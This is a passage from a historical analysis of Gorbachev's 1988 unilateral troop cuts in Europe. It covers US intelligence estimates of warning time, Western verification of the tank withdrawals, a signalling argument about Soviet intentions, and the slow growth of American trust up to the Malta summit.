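The most revealing loss was the ability to attack at short notice. Before the cuts, the American agencies estimated, Soviet forces in Central Europe needed at least two to three weeks to prepare for a sustained offensive. Afterwards, most of two fronts (a front is a Soviet group of armies) would first have to move up from the Soviet Union. In an estimate of September 1989, also released by the CIA, the agencies expected four to five weeks' warning of the most likely kind of attack. They thought the completed cuts would add about two weeks, provided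 NATO did not reduce its own forces. Giving NATO those extra weeks would be a much greater loss to a government planning an invasion than to one that wanted only to defend itself, since the agencies expected the remaining troops to be ready enough to hold off a sudden attack while reinforcements arrived.

But this loss was smaller than it sounds, because the agencies already considered an attack without mobilisation extremely unlikely and believed that Soviet planners preferred to prepare thoroughly. They worried more that Moscow might attack when only partly mobilised, if it saw a chance of a decisive victory or feared that NATO was about to gain the upper hand. They expected the cuts to make such an attack much harder by the early 1990s. The cuts therefore restricted an option that Moscow might have wanted in a crisis, but probably not the one it would have chosen with time to prepare.

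The troops in Eastern Europe also helped keep communist governments loyal to Moscow. In December 1988 American specialists thought that the cuts were too small to let the allies' armies challenge Soviet authority. Moscow was also less willing to use force there than it appeared. Brooks and Wohlforth note that Leonid Brezhnev's leadership had privately ruled out direct intervention in Poland in 1980 and 1981 as beyond Soviet means. The cuts therefore weakened a threat that Soviet leaders already doubted they could carry out. Giving up some control over the allies is also weaker evidence of Soviet intentions towards the West, because a Soviet Union with no wish to fight NATO might still have wanted to keep its allies.

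### What the generals thought

The political risk to Gorbachev is the hardest to judge. According to the Los Angeles Times' *At the Turning Point on Conventional Arms* (1988), nearly all the leading Soviet commanders had denounced unilateral cuts in Europe. In February 1988 Ivan Tretyak, a deputy defence minister, attacked Nikita Khrushchev's troop cuts of the late 1950s and warned against repeating them. That summer, military opposition apparently made Gorbachev shelve a plan to withdraw divisions from Hungary. The Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Finally Serves Up the Beef in Perestroika* notes that Khrushchev's cuts contributed to his fall. Almost all American specialists thought Gorbachev had won a bitter fight with the military. If so, he had taken the kind of personal risk that Bowen thinks American policymakers looked for.

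Yazov, however, later said that the military had given Gorbachev the data for the cuts, considered them reasonable and had no conflict with the political leadership. That is hard to reconcile with the public statements of 1988, or with the efforts of Gorbachev's adviser Chernyaev to work out how to win the officers' support. Perhaps the generals disliked the cuts but accepted the economic case for them. Bertram (1988), in *Gorbachev demonstrated weakness strength*, took the speech as proof of both a weak economy and Gorbachev's personal authority. That authority would have made it less risky for him to overrule his officers.

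Gorbachev could hope to win back some of the lost goodwill. The American agencies thought that further large unilateral cuts would provoke strong opposition in the defence establishment, but that he could largely overcome it by showing that NATO was also reducing its forces. That makes the cost partly reducible, although winning back the goodwill depended on NATO as well as on Gorbachev keeping his promise.

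A hostile leader might even have lost less political support over the cuts than a sincere one, because he could have told his generals in private that the cuts were temporary and that they would get better weapons later. Brooks and Wohlforth suggest that some hard-liners may have believed Gorbachev was offering them this bargain, and that he may have deliberately misled them. Both scholars find it hard to believe that he really meant to revive the challenge to the United States. Genuine anger among the officers would have reassured a Western observer more than calm, because it would have suggested that nobody had promised them a later build-up.

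### How a cut can save money and still be evidence

The money saved by a troop cut is a reason to ignore the signal, as the breathing-space hypothesis holds, only if the savings would have led an untrustworthy state to make the cut too. Suppose a cut brings a government benefits worth 3, including any political gains in the West, and the forces it removes are worth 1 to a trustworthy government and 5 to an untrustworthy one that wants the option of attacking. Only the trustworthy government makes the cut, so the cut is excellent evidence of trustworthiness even though the government gains from it. If the benefits rise to 6, both governments make the cut and observers learn nothing. If the benefits fall to zero, neither makes it. An economic motive can therefore make a signal possible by giving a peaceful government a reason to do something it would otherwise have found too risky. The argument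 in Kydd (2000) requires only that trustworthy states be more willing than untrustworthy ones to take the risk, which can be true even when both need the money.

Economic pressure does weaken the evidence from the headline figure of 500,000. Because of that pressure, the imaginary analyst put the chance that a hostile Soviet Union would announce such a cut at 0.6. Of her 100 possible Soviet Unions, 24 trustworthy ones and 42 hostile ones would announce it, so her belief that the real one was trustworthy rose only from 0.3 to 0.36.

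But she also knows where the cuts would fall. Suppose she thinks three-quarters of the trustworthy governments making such a cut would withdraw half their tanks from Eastern Europe, but only a third of the hostile ones would, because the rest would save money elsewhere. That leaves 18 trustworthy governments and 14 hostile ones, and her belief rises to 0.56. If Gorbachev had announced the same total but left the forward tanks in place, 6 trustworthy governments and 28 hostile ones would remain, and her belief would fall to 0.18. Both cuts might save about the same amount. These fractions are invented, like the earlier ones, but they show why the analyst should pay more attention to the 5,300 tanks than to the half million people.

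A sceptic can still object that a hostile government would have chosen to remove the forward tanks if its main aim was to slow NATO's modernisation, because those tanks frightened NATO most. If two-thirds of the hostile governments making the cut reasoned this way, 28 of them would remove the tanks, and the analyst's belief would reach only 0.39.

The appeal of the cuts as bait depends on the hostile government's timetable. If it wanted to be able to attack within two or three years, it would lose more than it gained by giving up half its forward tanks, so the cuts are good evidence against such a plan. If it expected to spend most of the 1990s repairing its economy, it would hardly miss the tanks in the meantime, provided it could put them back before it needed them. The director of the Defense Intelligence Agency feared a return to an arms build-up on this longer timetable. To rule that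 out, Western governments had to know what happened to the withdrawn tanks and how long Moscow would need to replace them.

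## What the West could check, and what Moscow could undo

A rival may see a cut without being able to verify it, or verify one that the other side could undo within weeks. A cut is visible if outsiders can see that something is happening, as when a trainload of tanks leaves a garrison in front of the press. It is verifiable in detail if they can count what has gone, compare the count with the promise and find out where the equipment went. It is hard to reverse if the state would need a long time, or have to make large sacrifices, to restore what it gave up. The time needed is called the rebuild time. Gorbachev's cuts were highly visible from the start. The West could verify some of them well and others hardly at all, and for the first year little except Gorbachev's reputation stopped Moscow from reversing them.

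### What Moscow let foreigners watch

The first tanks left Hungary on 25 April 1989, in front of more than 100 journalists. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Tanks Exit Hungary in Start of Partial Pullout* (1989), 31 T-64 tanks went by rail from the garrison town of Kiskunhalas, their gun barrels plugged and their tracks clamped to flat wagons. In May another 54 tanks and 600 soldiers left Sarbogard. The Los Angeles Times' *54 Soviet Tanks, 600 Troops Pulled Out of Hungary* described a parade, an army band and a Soviet soldier singing a patriotic song in Hungarian.

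These ceremonies were good publicity but weak verification. They covered 85 tanks, less than 2 percent of the 5,300 due to leave Eastern Europe, and the journalists could not follow the tanks across the border. A timetable that the commander of Soviet forces in Hungary had announced four days before the first departure gave observers more to check. A tank training regiment would start leaving on 5 June and an air defence regiment on 20 June, and a fighter regiment near Budapest would be gone by 1 December. Anyone living near those bases could see whether the army kept to these dates. For the first departures from Czechoslovakia, the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989) relied on Prague Radio, which reported a seven-mile convoy leaving Olomouc.

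Members of the US Congress saw more when Les Aspin and a dozen colleagues spent nearly two weeks in August touring Soviet units with members of a new Soviet parliamentary committee on defence. The House Armed Services Committee's *Status of the Soviet Union's Unilateral Force Reductions* (1989) reports that they visited a regiment in East Germany that had already adopted its new structure and a division near the Polish border that had not. Officers of that division said nobody had yet told them what their new structure would be.

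The delegation also received figures. A Soviet Public Inspection Group assigned to monitor the withdrawals reported on 8 August that 2,714 tanks and 24,509 troops had left Eastern Europe. About three weeks later, American intelligence analysts put the number of tanks at 2,700 to 2,800. The close match suggests that the Soviets reported honestly where the Americans could check. Moscow had published almost nothing about its progress in the western Soviet Union, where checking was harder.

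### Promised and observed

The most careful check on the cuts was secret. The National Intelligence Council compared each of Gorbachev's promises with what American agencies had observed by 1 September 1989, 16 months before the deadline.

| What Moscow promised | Promised | Observed | Share of promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Eastern Europe** | | | |
| Tanks | 5,300 | 2,700–2,800 | 51–53% |
| Tank divisions | 6 | 3 | 50% |
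| Air assault units | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| River-crossing units | 7 | 2 | 29% |
| Combat aircraft | 260–321 | 180 | 56–69% |
| Troops | 50,000 | No estimate | – |
| **Atlantic to the Urals** | | | |
| Tanks | 10,000 | 1,600 | 16% |
| Artillery pieces | 8,500 | 1,400 | 16% |
| Combat aircraft | 800 | 530 | 66% |
| Troops | 240,000 | No estimate | – |

Gorbachev had not given separate figures for the aircraft leaving Eastern Europe, so that row uses the range that Soviet spokesmen gave later.

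The analysts counted more tanks leaving Eastern Europe than leaving the wider zone that contains it because most of the withdrawn tanks went to units and bases inside the Soviet Union. A tank that moved from East Germany to a base west of the Urals had left Eastern Europe but was still in the zone. The 1,600 tanks in the lower half of the table were different ones, mostly old models from units that were closing down in the western Soviet Union. Even with these, the analysts had only seen the tanks disappear from their units, and they did not know where most of them had gone.

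The analysts gave no estimate of their own for the number of troops. Soviet spokesmen claimed that 31,800 had come home from "abroad", a figure that probably included Mongolia. The West was therefore least able to check the part of the pledge that made the headlines, the cut of half a million troops. This mattered less than it might have, because the forward tanks were better evidence of Soviet intentions than the troop total and much easier to count.

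Checking the wider zone was harder partly because nobody outside the Soviet government knew exactly how much equipment was there before the cuts. The National Intelligence Council started from 44,000 Soviet tanks, while the House Armed Services Committee used a published count of 37,000. The lower figure left out stored tanks, which may explain much of the gap. But the gap of 7,000 was larger than the 4,700 tanks Moscow had promised to cut inside the western Soviet Union. Without an agreed starting point, an observer could confirm that particular units had lost their tanks but not that the total had fallen by the promised amount.

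By 1 January 1990 the observed cuts in the zone had risen to 3,260 tanks, 2,120 artillery pieces and 580 aircraft, according to the National Intelligence Council's *The Direction of Change in the Warsaw Pact* (1990). Halfway through the two years, Moscow had made about a third of the promised tank cuts, a quarter of the artillery cuts and nearly three-quarters of the aircraft cuts. The figures for Eastern Europe had barely changed since September, because the army had already finished the withdrawals planned for 1989. The analysts still expected Moscow to complete the cuts on schedule.

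### Where the tanks and guns went

In the weeks after the speech, Soviet officials promised more than Gorbachev had. A general on the Soviet General Staff said in December 1988 that the army would scrap much of the withdrawn units' equipment, including the latest tanks. On 16 January 1989 Marshal Akhromeyev said the army would destroy all 5,000 tanks leaving Eastern Europe. Two days later Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would destroy half of all 10,000 tanks being cut and convert the other half to civilian use.

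The promises then weakened. In April the commander of Soviet forces in East Germany said that some of the tanks would go into storage beyond the Urals. On 19 May Mikhail Moiseyev, the new chief of the General Staff, reserved the right to keep equipment from Eastern Europe instead of destroying it. By July the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, was openly saying that some tanks were going to other units and some into storage, and that the ones the army was destroying dated from the 1950s and 1960s.

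Yazov's account fits what American analysts observed. The T-64s that left Eastern Europe were older than the T-80s that stayed, but they were still capable tanks. Inside the Soviet Union they replaced much older models, such as the T-54 and the T-10, which were melted down. The Soviet Union could therefore cut 10,000 tanks and lose mainly the ones it needed least. Fred Iklé had warned that Moscow might discard only its oldest tanks. That was largely true of the tanks it destroyed, but not of those it withdrew. The forward forces did lose T-64s, and the analysts found no net increase in the newest tanks there to make up for them.

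The army also exchanged regiments between divisions when it withdrew the six tank divisions. Before the cuts, a tank division had three tank regiments and one motorised rifle regiment, which is infantry in armoured vehicles. When a division left, its rifle regiment stayed and joined another division, which sent home one of its tank regiments in exchange. According to the House Armed Services Committee, each departure therefore removed about 375 tanks instead of 320. Soviet officers explained that the remaining divisions needed more infantry, so sending a rifle regiment home and then bringing it back made little sense.

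The exchange was good for NATO on tanks, but most of the artillery from the withdrawn divisions stayed too. Soviet spokesmen claimed that about 700 artillery pieces had left "abroad". American analysts had seen 36 leave Eastern Europe, all rocket launchers on railway wagons. Meanwhile the army was enlarging the artillery battalions in the remaining divisions from 18 guns to 24. Phillip Karber, a defence analyst who travelled with the delegation, calculated that this could add more than 1,200 artillery pieces to the Soviet forces in Eastern Europe. Gorbachev had never promised to withdraw a particular number of guns from the region, so the army was not breaking his pledge, but it was working against the pledge's purpose.

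Several of the experts with the delegation thought these deviations were not a deliberate attempt by Moscow to deceive the West. They pointed out that Gorbachev had imposed the cuts on a General Staff that had opposed them, and that the generals were probably trying to keep as much fighting strength as they could. The National Intelligence Council also thought the army had adjusted its plans as it went along. This explanation was more reassuring than deception, but it meant that the West could not take the word of the people carrying out the cuts.

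### Why the analysts still called the withdrawal real

Despite all this, the National Intelligence Council concluded that the withdrawal was "real" and would reduce Soviet fighting strength in Eastern Europe. The Defense Intelligence Agency, whose director had dissented from the majority in February, helped coordinate the memorandum.

The main reason was military, since a large attack depended on tanks and the Soviets would remove half of theirs from Eastern Europe. The number of regiments able to manoeuvre on the battlefield would fall from 120 to 96. The analysts expected the remaining divisions to receive many more infantry vehicles, but judged that even a large addition of well-equipped infantry could not fully make up for the lost tanks.

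The replacements were also arriving slowly. In a November 1989 memorandum, which the CIA has since released, the analysts calculated that the Soviet forces in East Germany needed about 1,800 more armoured troop carriers and 400 more artillery pieces to complete their new structure. Only about 450 carriers and 100 guns had arrived, while almost 2,000 tanks had left. The army was too short of men to bring its divisions there above about 85 percent of full strength. The analysts concluded that the cuts would almost eliminate the already limited Soviet ability to attack at short notice.

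The analysts also had a political reason. They believed that Gorbachev wanted a treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which the two alliances had been negotiating since March. A secret build-up in East Germany would have put the treaty at risk for a small, temporary advantage, and the West would almost certainly have found out quickly. This argument is weaker than the military one because it relies on a view of what Gorbachev wanted, which was the question in dispute.

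The word "real" applied only to the change in the forces. The analysts said the cuts were consistent with four aims: making the West feel less threatened, persuading NATO to relax its defence efforts, reaching a treaty and relieving the Soviet economy. A government that planned to rearm later could have had all four. According to the editors who published the National Intelligence Council memorandum online, Bush administration officials who believed in Gorbachev felt it proved them right. But others who were arguing for cuts in American defence hesitated because of the memorandum's warning about a smaller and more modern Soviet force.

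People who agreed on the numbers could still disagree about whether the new structure was defensive. A tank division would fall from over 300 tanks to 250, and a motorised rifle division from about 260 or 270 to 155. The National Intelligence Council described the result as a force best suited to defence that could still carry out smaller attacks. Edward Warner of the RAND Corporation told Congress that the new divisions would be equally good at attack and defence, and that their mix of infantry, tanks and artillery could help them break through NATO's line.

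To settle the matter, the delegation asked to see the doctrine itself. At the academy for senior officers in Moscow, it watched a simulated exercise meant to demonstrate the new defensive thinking. The Soviet side would respond to an invasion with a counterstrike and, if that failed, with a larger one amounting to a counteroffensive. The officer in charge insisted that Soviet ground forces had no plans to cross the border, but the delegation did not believe him. Soldiers who can push an enemy back to a border can usually continue past it, so an outsider could not have verified this part of the pledge without knowing what the officers intended.

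### How many days the cuts added

The agencies could at least estimate how long the Soviet Union would need to prepare an attack, and they did so in September 1989. The National Intelligence Council later presented the results for before and after the cuts on the same basis. The figures include the smaller unilateral cuts that every Warsaw Pact ally except Romania had announced, about 81,000 troops and 2,750 tanks in total.

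| Type of attack | Days to prepare before the cuts | Days to prepare after the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Three fronts, with time for training | 14–21 | 35–45 |
| Four fronts, with time for training | 28–35 | 40–50 |
| Three fronts, without training | 7–14 | 9–16 |
| Four fronts, without training | 14–21 | 18–25 |

The agencies expected the cuts to add about two weeks of preparation time to the four-front attack with training, which they considered the most likely. The increase was larger for the three-front attack, which was the quickest well-prepared option and relied more on forces already in Eastern Europe. The two to three weeks of preparation in the agencies' February Estimate matches the three-front attack, so comparing it with the 40 to 50 days for four fronts would make the cuts look more effective than they were.

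Most of the extra time would have been spent on training. To replace the lost tanks, the Soviet army would have had to call up reservists to fill divisions in the western Soviet Union that had few soldiers in peacetime, then bring those divisions forward. If Moscow was willing to send the reservists into battle without further training, the cuts would have delayed an attack by only two to four days. The agencies thought Soviet commanders would consider such an attack very risky, but the agencies did not rule it out.

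Some of the growth in warning time since the early 1980s did not come from Gorbachev's decision. In 1984 the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union would need 10 to 12 days to prepare a three-front attack. By 1989, before counting any of the cuts, they had raised the estimate to 14 to 21 days because NATO was stronger, Soviet units were less ready, and the agencies understood Soviet preparations better.

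The analysts also treated the days of preparation as days of warning, which holds only if NATO notices the preparations immediately and believes what it sees. If NATO answered the Soviet cuts with cuts of its own, Moscow would need a smaller force and less time to prepare, so NATO could lose some of its extra warning.

### Withdrawing a tank and destroying it

After the cuts, an attack would take longer to prepare but was still possible. According to the November memorandum, Soviet commanders would still have fairly high confidence in a deep offensive against NATO if they had enough time to mobilise. The tanks had left by train and could return the same way. The army had also moved half of its light bombers from the forward area to the western Soviet Union, and these could return even faster.

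The congressional delegation saw a less reversible cut at a Soviet site for eliminating missiles under the INF Treaty, where it watched workers destroy a launcher for the SS-20, a nuclear missile that could reach Western Europe. The House Armed Services Committee reasoned that moving tanks back gives the other side more warning but leaves a fully mobilised army as strong as before, while destroying them weakens even that army, and the state cannot quickly repair the loss. The committee considered storage beyond the Urals better than storage in the western Soviet Union, because the tanks would have further to travel, but clearly worse than destruction. It found no sign that the army had begun to destroy or convert tanks on a large scale.

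Destroying the tanks would not have made the cuts permanent. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the Soviet Union built 3,500 tanks in 1988. At that rate, it could have replaced all 5,300 tanks from Eastern Europe in about a year and a half. Akhromeyev told Congress that production in 1989 would be only 1,700, at which rate replacing them would have taken about three years. Tanks kept in storage, by contrast, could be returned to the front within weeks.

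Withdrawal alone offered good protection against an attack in the next year or two, because it would give NATO more warning. The director of the Defense Intelligence Agency feared a build-up in the mid-1990s. Storing the withdrawn equipment offered no protection against that, and even destroying it would have delayed the build-up by only a few years, so the West would have had to keep watching the arms factories.

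### What closed the way back

The Soviet Union's allies did the most to make the withdrawal hard to reverse. The communist governments of Eastern Europe lost power during 1989, and their successors wanted all Soviet troops out. Early in 1990, Czechoslovakia reached an agreement for all Soviet troops to leave the country by June 1991, and Hungary wanted the same deadline. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Union Agrees to Withdraw Troops From Hungary by Mid-'91* reports that talks with Hungary broke down when Moscow insisted on the end of August, but that Moscow gave way within days. The two governments signed an agreement in March, and two days later the first of the remaining 49,700 Soviet troops in Hungary were preparing to leave, according to the AP Archive's *Soviet Troops Begin Hungarian Pull-Out* (1990).

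These agreements raised the number of Soviet divisions due to leave Eastern Europe from six to at least 11. More importantly, they made the withdrawal harder to reverse. In 1989 Moscow could have sent the troops back just by giving an order, but after the agreements it would have to get the consent of governments that had just told it to leave, or invade their countries.

The National Intelligence Council also noted that a Soviet attack would have depended heavily on these countries. Their armies made up nearly half of the Warsaw Pact forces that would have attacked first in Central Europe, and Soviet reinforcements would have needed the countries' railways, roads and police to reach the front. By April 1990 the Council believed that Soviet planners could count on none of this, and it wrote that the Warsaw Pact no longer posed a significant offensive threat to NATO. It gave the political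 changes more weight than the tank withdrawals.

Gorbachev's original signal did not include the part of the withdrawal that became hardest to reverse. He had promised to remove six divisions and keep 24, and he could have changed his mind about either. The commitment became firm when other governments gained the power and the wish to enforce it.

The CFE Treaty, which the 22 members of the two alliances signed in Paris in November 1990, made the reductions harder to reverse. It limited each alliance to 20,000 tanks in the Atlantic-to-the-Urals zone, where the Warsaw Pact had almost 50,000 in 1988. States had to destroy most of the equipment above their limits or convert it to other uses, exchange detailed figures on their forces and admit foreign inspectors. The unilateral cuts had lacked an agreed starting point, a right to inspect and a duty to destroy equipment.

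While the treaty was under negotiation, American analysts had predicted that cuts on this scale would leave the Soviet Union unable to conquer Western Europe, even after fully mobilising its forces in the zone. Their prediction depended on NATO keeping its own forces at the same level and the Soviet Union destroying the surplus equipment.

Moscow partly avoided the second condition. Before the signing, the Soviet army moved tens of thousands of tanks, guns and armoured vehicles east of the Urals. The treaty covered only equipment inside the zone at the time of signing, so Moscow did not have to destroy what it had moved. In 1989, American analysts had reported evidence that Moscow planned to store many of its surplus tanks there.

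The move broke no rule, since the treaty did not yet exist. It also gave NATO more warning of an attack, because tanks in Siberia were far from West Germany. But it left the Soviet Union with a large reserve it could bring back in a crisis, and Western governments complained that this defeated the treaty's purpose. The dispute delayed ratification. Moscow settled it in June 1991 by promising to destroy or convert 14,500 pieces of the equipment it had moved. It made that promise outside the treaty, whose inspectors had no right to go east of the Urals and count.

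## How long Western leaders took to believe

Western leaders had to decide what to make of Gorbachev long before the CFE Treaty gave them a right to inspect his army. Some trusted him before he announced any cuts, while others still had doubts a year later. It is hard to say when "the West" came to see the cuts as genuine, partly because the word can cover three beliefs:

- Moscow would carry out the cuts.
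- The cuts would reduce the military threat to the West.
- Soviet aims had changed, so Moscow no longer wanted to exploit Western weakness.

Only the last of these beliefs is that Moscow was trustworthy in Kydd's sense, and people could hold one without the others. The director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, for example, doubted Moscow's long-term aims, but his agency helped coordinate the finding that the withdrawals were real. Someone could also think Gorbachev was sincere and still expect his generals to obstruct him.

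Secret estimates and records of meetings show what officials wrote or said at the time. Officials were often franker about their private doubts in their memoirs, but they wrote those knowing how the Cold War had ended.

### What the agencies expected in November 1988

American intelligence agencies could believe in a Soviet retreat when they saw strong reasons for one. In the CIA's *USSR* (1988), a March estimate on the war in Afghanistan, they judged that Moscow had firmly decided to leave, and put the chance of a delay or reversal at perhaps less than one in five. They were right about Afghanistan but found a retreat from Europe much harder to imagine.

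Their estimate on arms control in Europe, also released by the CIA, used information up to 17 November 1988, less than three weeks before the speech. The agencies believed Moscow would rather trade cuts with NATO than make them alone, because a trade would preserve the military balance. They thought an acceptable agreement might take years or prove impossible. NATO's proposal at the time would have required the Warsaw Pact to give up about 25,000 tanks and NATO about 900. The agencies were sure the Pact would refuse, but two years later its members agreed to a deeper cut in the CFE Treaty.

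The agencies thought Moscow could win political support in Western Europe by unilaterally withdrawing some of its troops, especially all those in Hungary, but they could not predict whether or when it would. They also warned that Moscow might pass off a reorganisation of its army as a cut. The National Security Archive considers their assessment a complete misjudgment. That is fair about the size of the cuts, but the agencies had identified the right kind of gesture, and the reorganisation of the remaining divisions did later make the cuts harder to assess.

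Douglas MacEachin, who directed Soviet analysis at the CIA, was testifying at a closed hearing of the Senate Intelligence Committee during Gorbachev's speech. He expected Gorbachev to reduce the military's share of Soviet resources, but he called the story of very large cuts "plausible but totally unfounded". Before the hearing ended, news arrived that Gorbachev had announced a cut of 500,000 troops. MacEachin then admitted that if his analysts had predicted such a cut a week earlier, "we would have been told we were crazy". They had struggled to get even a possible cut of 50,000 to 60,000 taken seriously.

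He also told the senators that the CIA had never really studied the Soviet Union as a political system that might transform itself. Had such a study existed, he said, the agency could not have published it, and people would have called for his head. The analysts therefore had little basis for judging what a trustworthy Soviet Union would do, which they needed to know to interpret the cuts. Their surprise could not settle whether Soviet intent was peaceful, because a huge unilateral cut might be just as unexpected from a peaceful government as from a hostile one.

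The speech quickly changed what the agencies expected Moscow to do next, though they had not yet agreed on why it was making concessions. In November 1988 they thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to withdraw short-range missile launchers from Eastern Europe unilaterally. By April 1989 they expected Gorbachev to announce unilateral cuts in short-range nuclear forces, perhaps that year, and he did so in May.

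### Reagan and Bush on the day of the speech

The Soviet leadership knew that a new president would want time. Two days before the speech, the official news agency Tass called this "perfectly natural" but urged the incoming administration not to "drag out this period", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Gorbachev to Meet Reagan, Bush* (1988).

Reagan seemed to have no doubt that the cuts would happen. "It was not a proposal, it was a decision," he told reporters at Governors Island, and said he heartily approved. But according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev to Cut Troops* (1988), he also said that the United States would "have to wait and see" how to respond, and that it would be ready to reduce Western forces as long as "this left us with a superiority". His opinion of Soviet aims had already softened by that spring, when he said in Moscow that calling the Soviet Union an evil empire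 belonged to another era, so the troop cuts cannot have created his trust in Gorbachev.

Bush left the talking to Reagan in front of the press and said little more in private. According to the American record, reproduced in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Cold War* (1988), the private meeting lasted only 25 minutes. Reagan told Gorbachev that he had received a brief report on the speech and it all sounded good to him. Bush said he had no intention of stalling but wanted to work out prudent policies first. Over lunch, according to the National Security Archive, Bush's only comment on the speech was that he had seen it on television and every seat seemed to be taken. Gorbachev repeatedly told Bush that the Soviet proposals would make his life easier.

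American diplomats were equally restrained. The State Department's report to US allies on the meeting mentioned the troop cuts only in passing. Michael Armacost, one of the department's most senior officials, told Pakistan's ambassador that he expected Moscow to leave Afghanistan by the February deadline, but he dismissed the proposals on Afghanistan in Gorbachev's speech as neither new nor serious.

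On 26 December the American ambassador in Moscow, Jack Matlock, visited Alexander Yakovlev, a Politburo member and one of Gorbachev's closest allies. Matlock promised continuity but said bluntly that Washington would not be ready to negotiate on strategic arms by 15 February, because Bush needed time for a thorough study. Yakovlev replied that Gorbachev had gone to New York precisely to prevent a long pause. Less than three weeks after the speech, the Soviet leadership knew that the speech had not brought a quick American response.

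### The policy review and the two camps

Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, was the leading sceptic in the new administration. In his 1998 memoir with Bush, Scowcroft recalled seeing little military significance in the speech. He worried that it had created a "heady atmosphere of optimism". He thought that if Bush met Gorbachev early without concrete results, Gorbachev could use the good feeling to declare the Cold War over, and Westerners would relax their guard. Scowcroft had seen the détente of the 1970s end in disappointment. The new secretary of state, James Baker, suspected that Gorbachev wanted to split NATO.

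Scowcroft doubted Gorbachev's motives as well as whether the cuts would happen. According to the CIA's *At Cold War's End*, a collection of estimates introduced by the agency's historian Benjamin Fischer, he believed that Gorbachev wanted to revive the Soviet Union so that it could compete with the West. He thought this made Gorbachev potentially more dangerous than earlier Soviet leaders, whose aggression had repeatedly saved the West from its own wishful thinking. If Scowcroft had held this view without exception, no withdrawal of tanks could have reassured him, because any concession might have been part of a cleverer strategy. He eventually changed his mind, and wrote that he had felt this way "especially before 1990".

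On 15 February 1989, as the last Soviet troops left Afghanistan, Bush ordered a review of policy towards the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. The review took longer than he had expected, and some of his advisers wanted to start talking to Gorbachev at once. The Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media's *Talking Points on the Malta Meeting* describes these months as a "pause" in diplomacy while the administration worked out a new policy.

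In the CIA's *Gorbachev's Economic Programs* (1988), an estimate finished about two weeks after the speech, the agencies wrote that the cuts could allow Moscow to buy fewer weapons. They also thought Gorbachev needed calm abroad so badly that the West had considerable leverage over him. The director of the Defense Intelligence Agency disagreed about the near term, arguing that Gorbachev could get what he wanted from the arms industry without disrupting current weapons programmes. Another estimate that month found no clear sign of new thinking or tighter budgets in Soviet nuclear forces, so even people who believed in the troop cuts had reason to fear Soviet missiles.

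By April the agencies could not agree on Soviet aims. They usually put dissent in footnotes, but the National Intelligence Council's *Soviet Policy Toward the West* (1989) has a section headed "Disagreements" in the main text. One camp thought the changes were largely tactical, meant to give Moscow a breathing space. These analysts pointed out that earlier reforms had failed and earlier periods of détente had not lasted, and they saw a serious risk that Moscow would become combative again once its economy improved. The other camp believed Gorbachev was rethinking Soviet interests and ideology. They saw the withdrawal from Afghanistan and Moscow's growing tolerance of power sharing in Eastern Europe as historic changes that would probably have enough momentum to last.

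The two camps agreed about the next five to seven years. Most analysts thought the process Gorbachev had started would probably change Soviet behaviour permanently if it continued, whether or not the leadership intended this. The agencies thought his reforms went much further than Khrushchev's or Brezhnev's, and they saw little chance that a successor would undo all his policies or return to a major military build-up.

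The military effect caused less disagreement. In the full text, which the CIA has released, the agencies again expected the cuts to make a short-notice attack much less likely. They also noted that Soviet factories had built more tanks in 1988 than in any other year since the Second World War.

The agencies named three things to watch for over the next two to three years: real liberalisation in Eastern Europe, full completion of the announced cuts, and a substantial shift of arms factories to civilian production. A government that wanted only a breathing space might well have done the last two, so liberalisation in Eastern Europe was the best test of whether Soviet aims had changed.

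### From Texas to Malta

Bush presented the results of his review at Texas A&M University on 12 May 1989. He said the United States should "move beyond containment" and bring the Soviet Union into the international community, but that Moscow would have to earn a new relationship because "promises are never enough". The first 31 tanks had left Hungary less than three weeks earlier, so Bush could reasonably say that most of the troop cuts were still promises. But the Soviet army had already left Afghanistan.

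Baker had been meeting Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, since March. The day before Bush's speech, Gorbachev told Baker in Moscow that the Soviet Union would unilaterally withdraw 500 nuclear warheads from Eastern Europe. NATO was then quarrelling over whether to modernise its own short-range nuclear missiles, so the offer could easily look like an attempt to split the alliance.

At the NATO summit in Brussels on 29 and 30 May, Bush proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union each keep no more than 275,000 troops on foreign soil in Europe. That would have meant withdrawing about 325,000 Soviet troops and 30,000 Americans. Moscow had unilaterally promised to withdraw only 50,000 from Eastern Europe. Bush also wanted a treaty within six to twelve months. He could make this offer without trusting Gorbachev, because inspectors could check compliance with a treaty and NATO would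 give up much less than the Warsaw Pact.

In July, after visiting Poland and Hungary, Bush wrote privately to Gorbachev to suggest a meeting. Baker and Shevardnadze met in Paris that month and in Wyoming in September, where Shevardnadze dropped the demand that a treaty on strategic nuclear arms depend on an agreement limiting American missile defences. Shevardnadze was also strikingly candid for a rival. Fischer notes that he repeatedly warned Baker that the reforms might unleash nationalism inside the Soviet Union.

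By late 1989, according to the CIA history, members of the administration had come to agree that Gorbachev was "for real", but they doubted that he could stay in power. They now saw this doubt as a reason to sign agreements quickly, before a less accommodating successor took over.

Bush and Gorbachev met off Malta on 2 and 3 December, almost a year after Governors Island. The History News Network's *Previously Secret Documents from Soviet and U.S. Files on the 1989 Meeting* (2009) reports that Bush arrived determined to avoid arms control but realised during the talks that Gorbachev was offering an arms race in reverse. According to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Cold War/Malta Summit*, Bush told Gorbachev he wanted the Soviet reforms to succeed, and the two discussed trade and credit. Bush later wrote that the meeting had made him "confident that Gorbachev was sincere" in trying to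 match his words with actions.

That is evidence that Bush expected Gorbachev to keep his promises, but weaker evidence that he thought Soviet aims had permanently changed. The Berlin Wall had also fallen by then, so Bush was basing his judgment on far more than the troop cuts.

### Europeans and the public

Many people in Western Europe felt safer well before Bush did. On the day Gorbachev gave his speech in New York, the American arms control adviser Paul Nitze met Italian ministers in Rome. The defence minister, Valerio Zanone, complained that support for defence spending was hard to maintain because parliaments were "becoming infected with the sense of diminished threat". That sense must have come from events before the speech. The foreign minister, Giulio Andreotti, hoped that Bush would continue Reagan's effort to halve strategic nuclear weapons, although he and Nitze also worried about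 the effects of further nuclear reductions.

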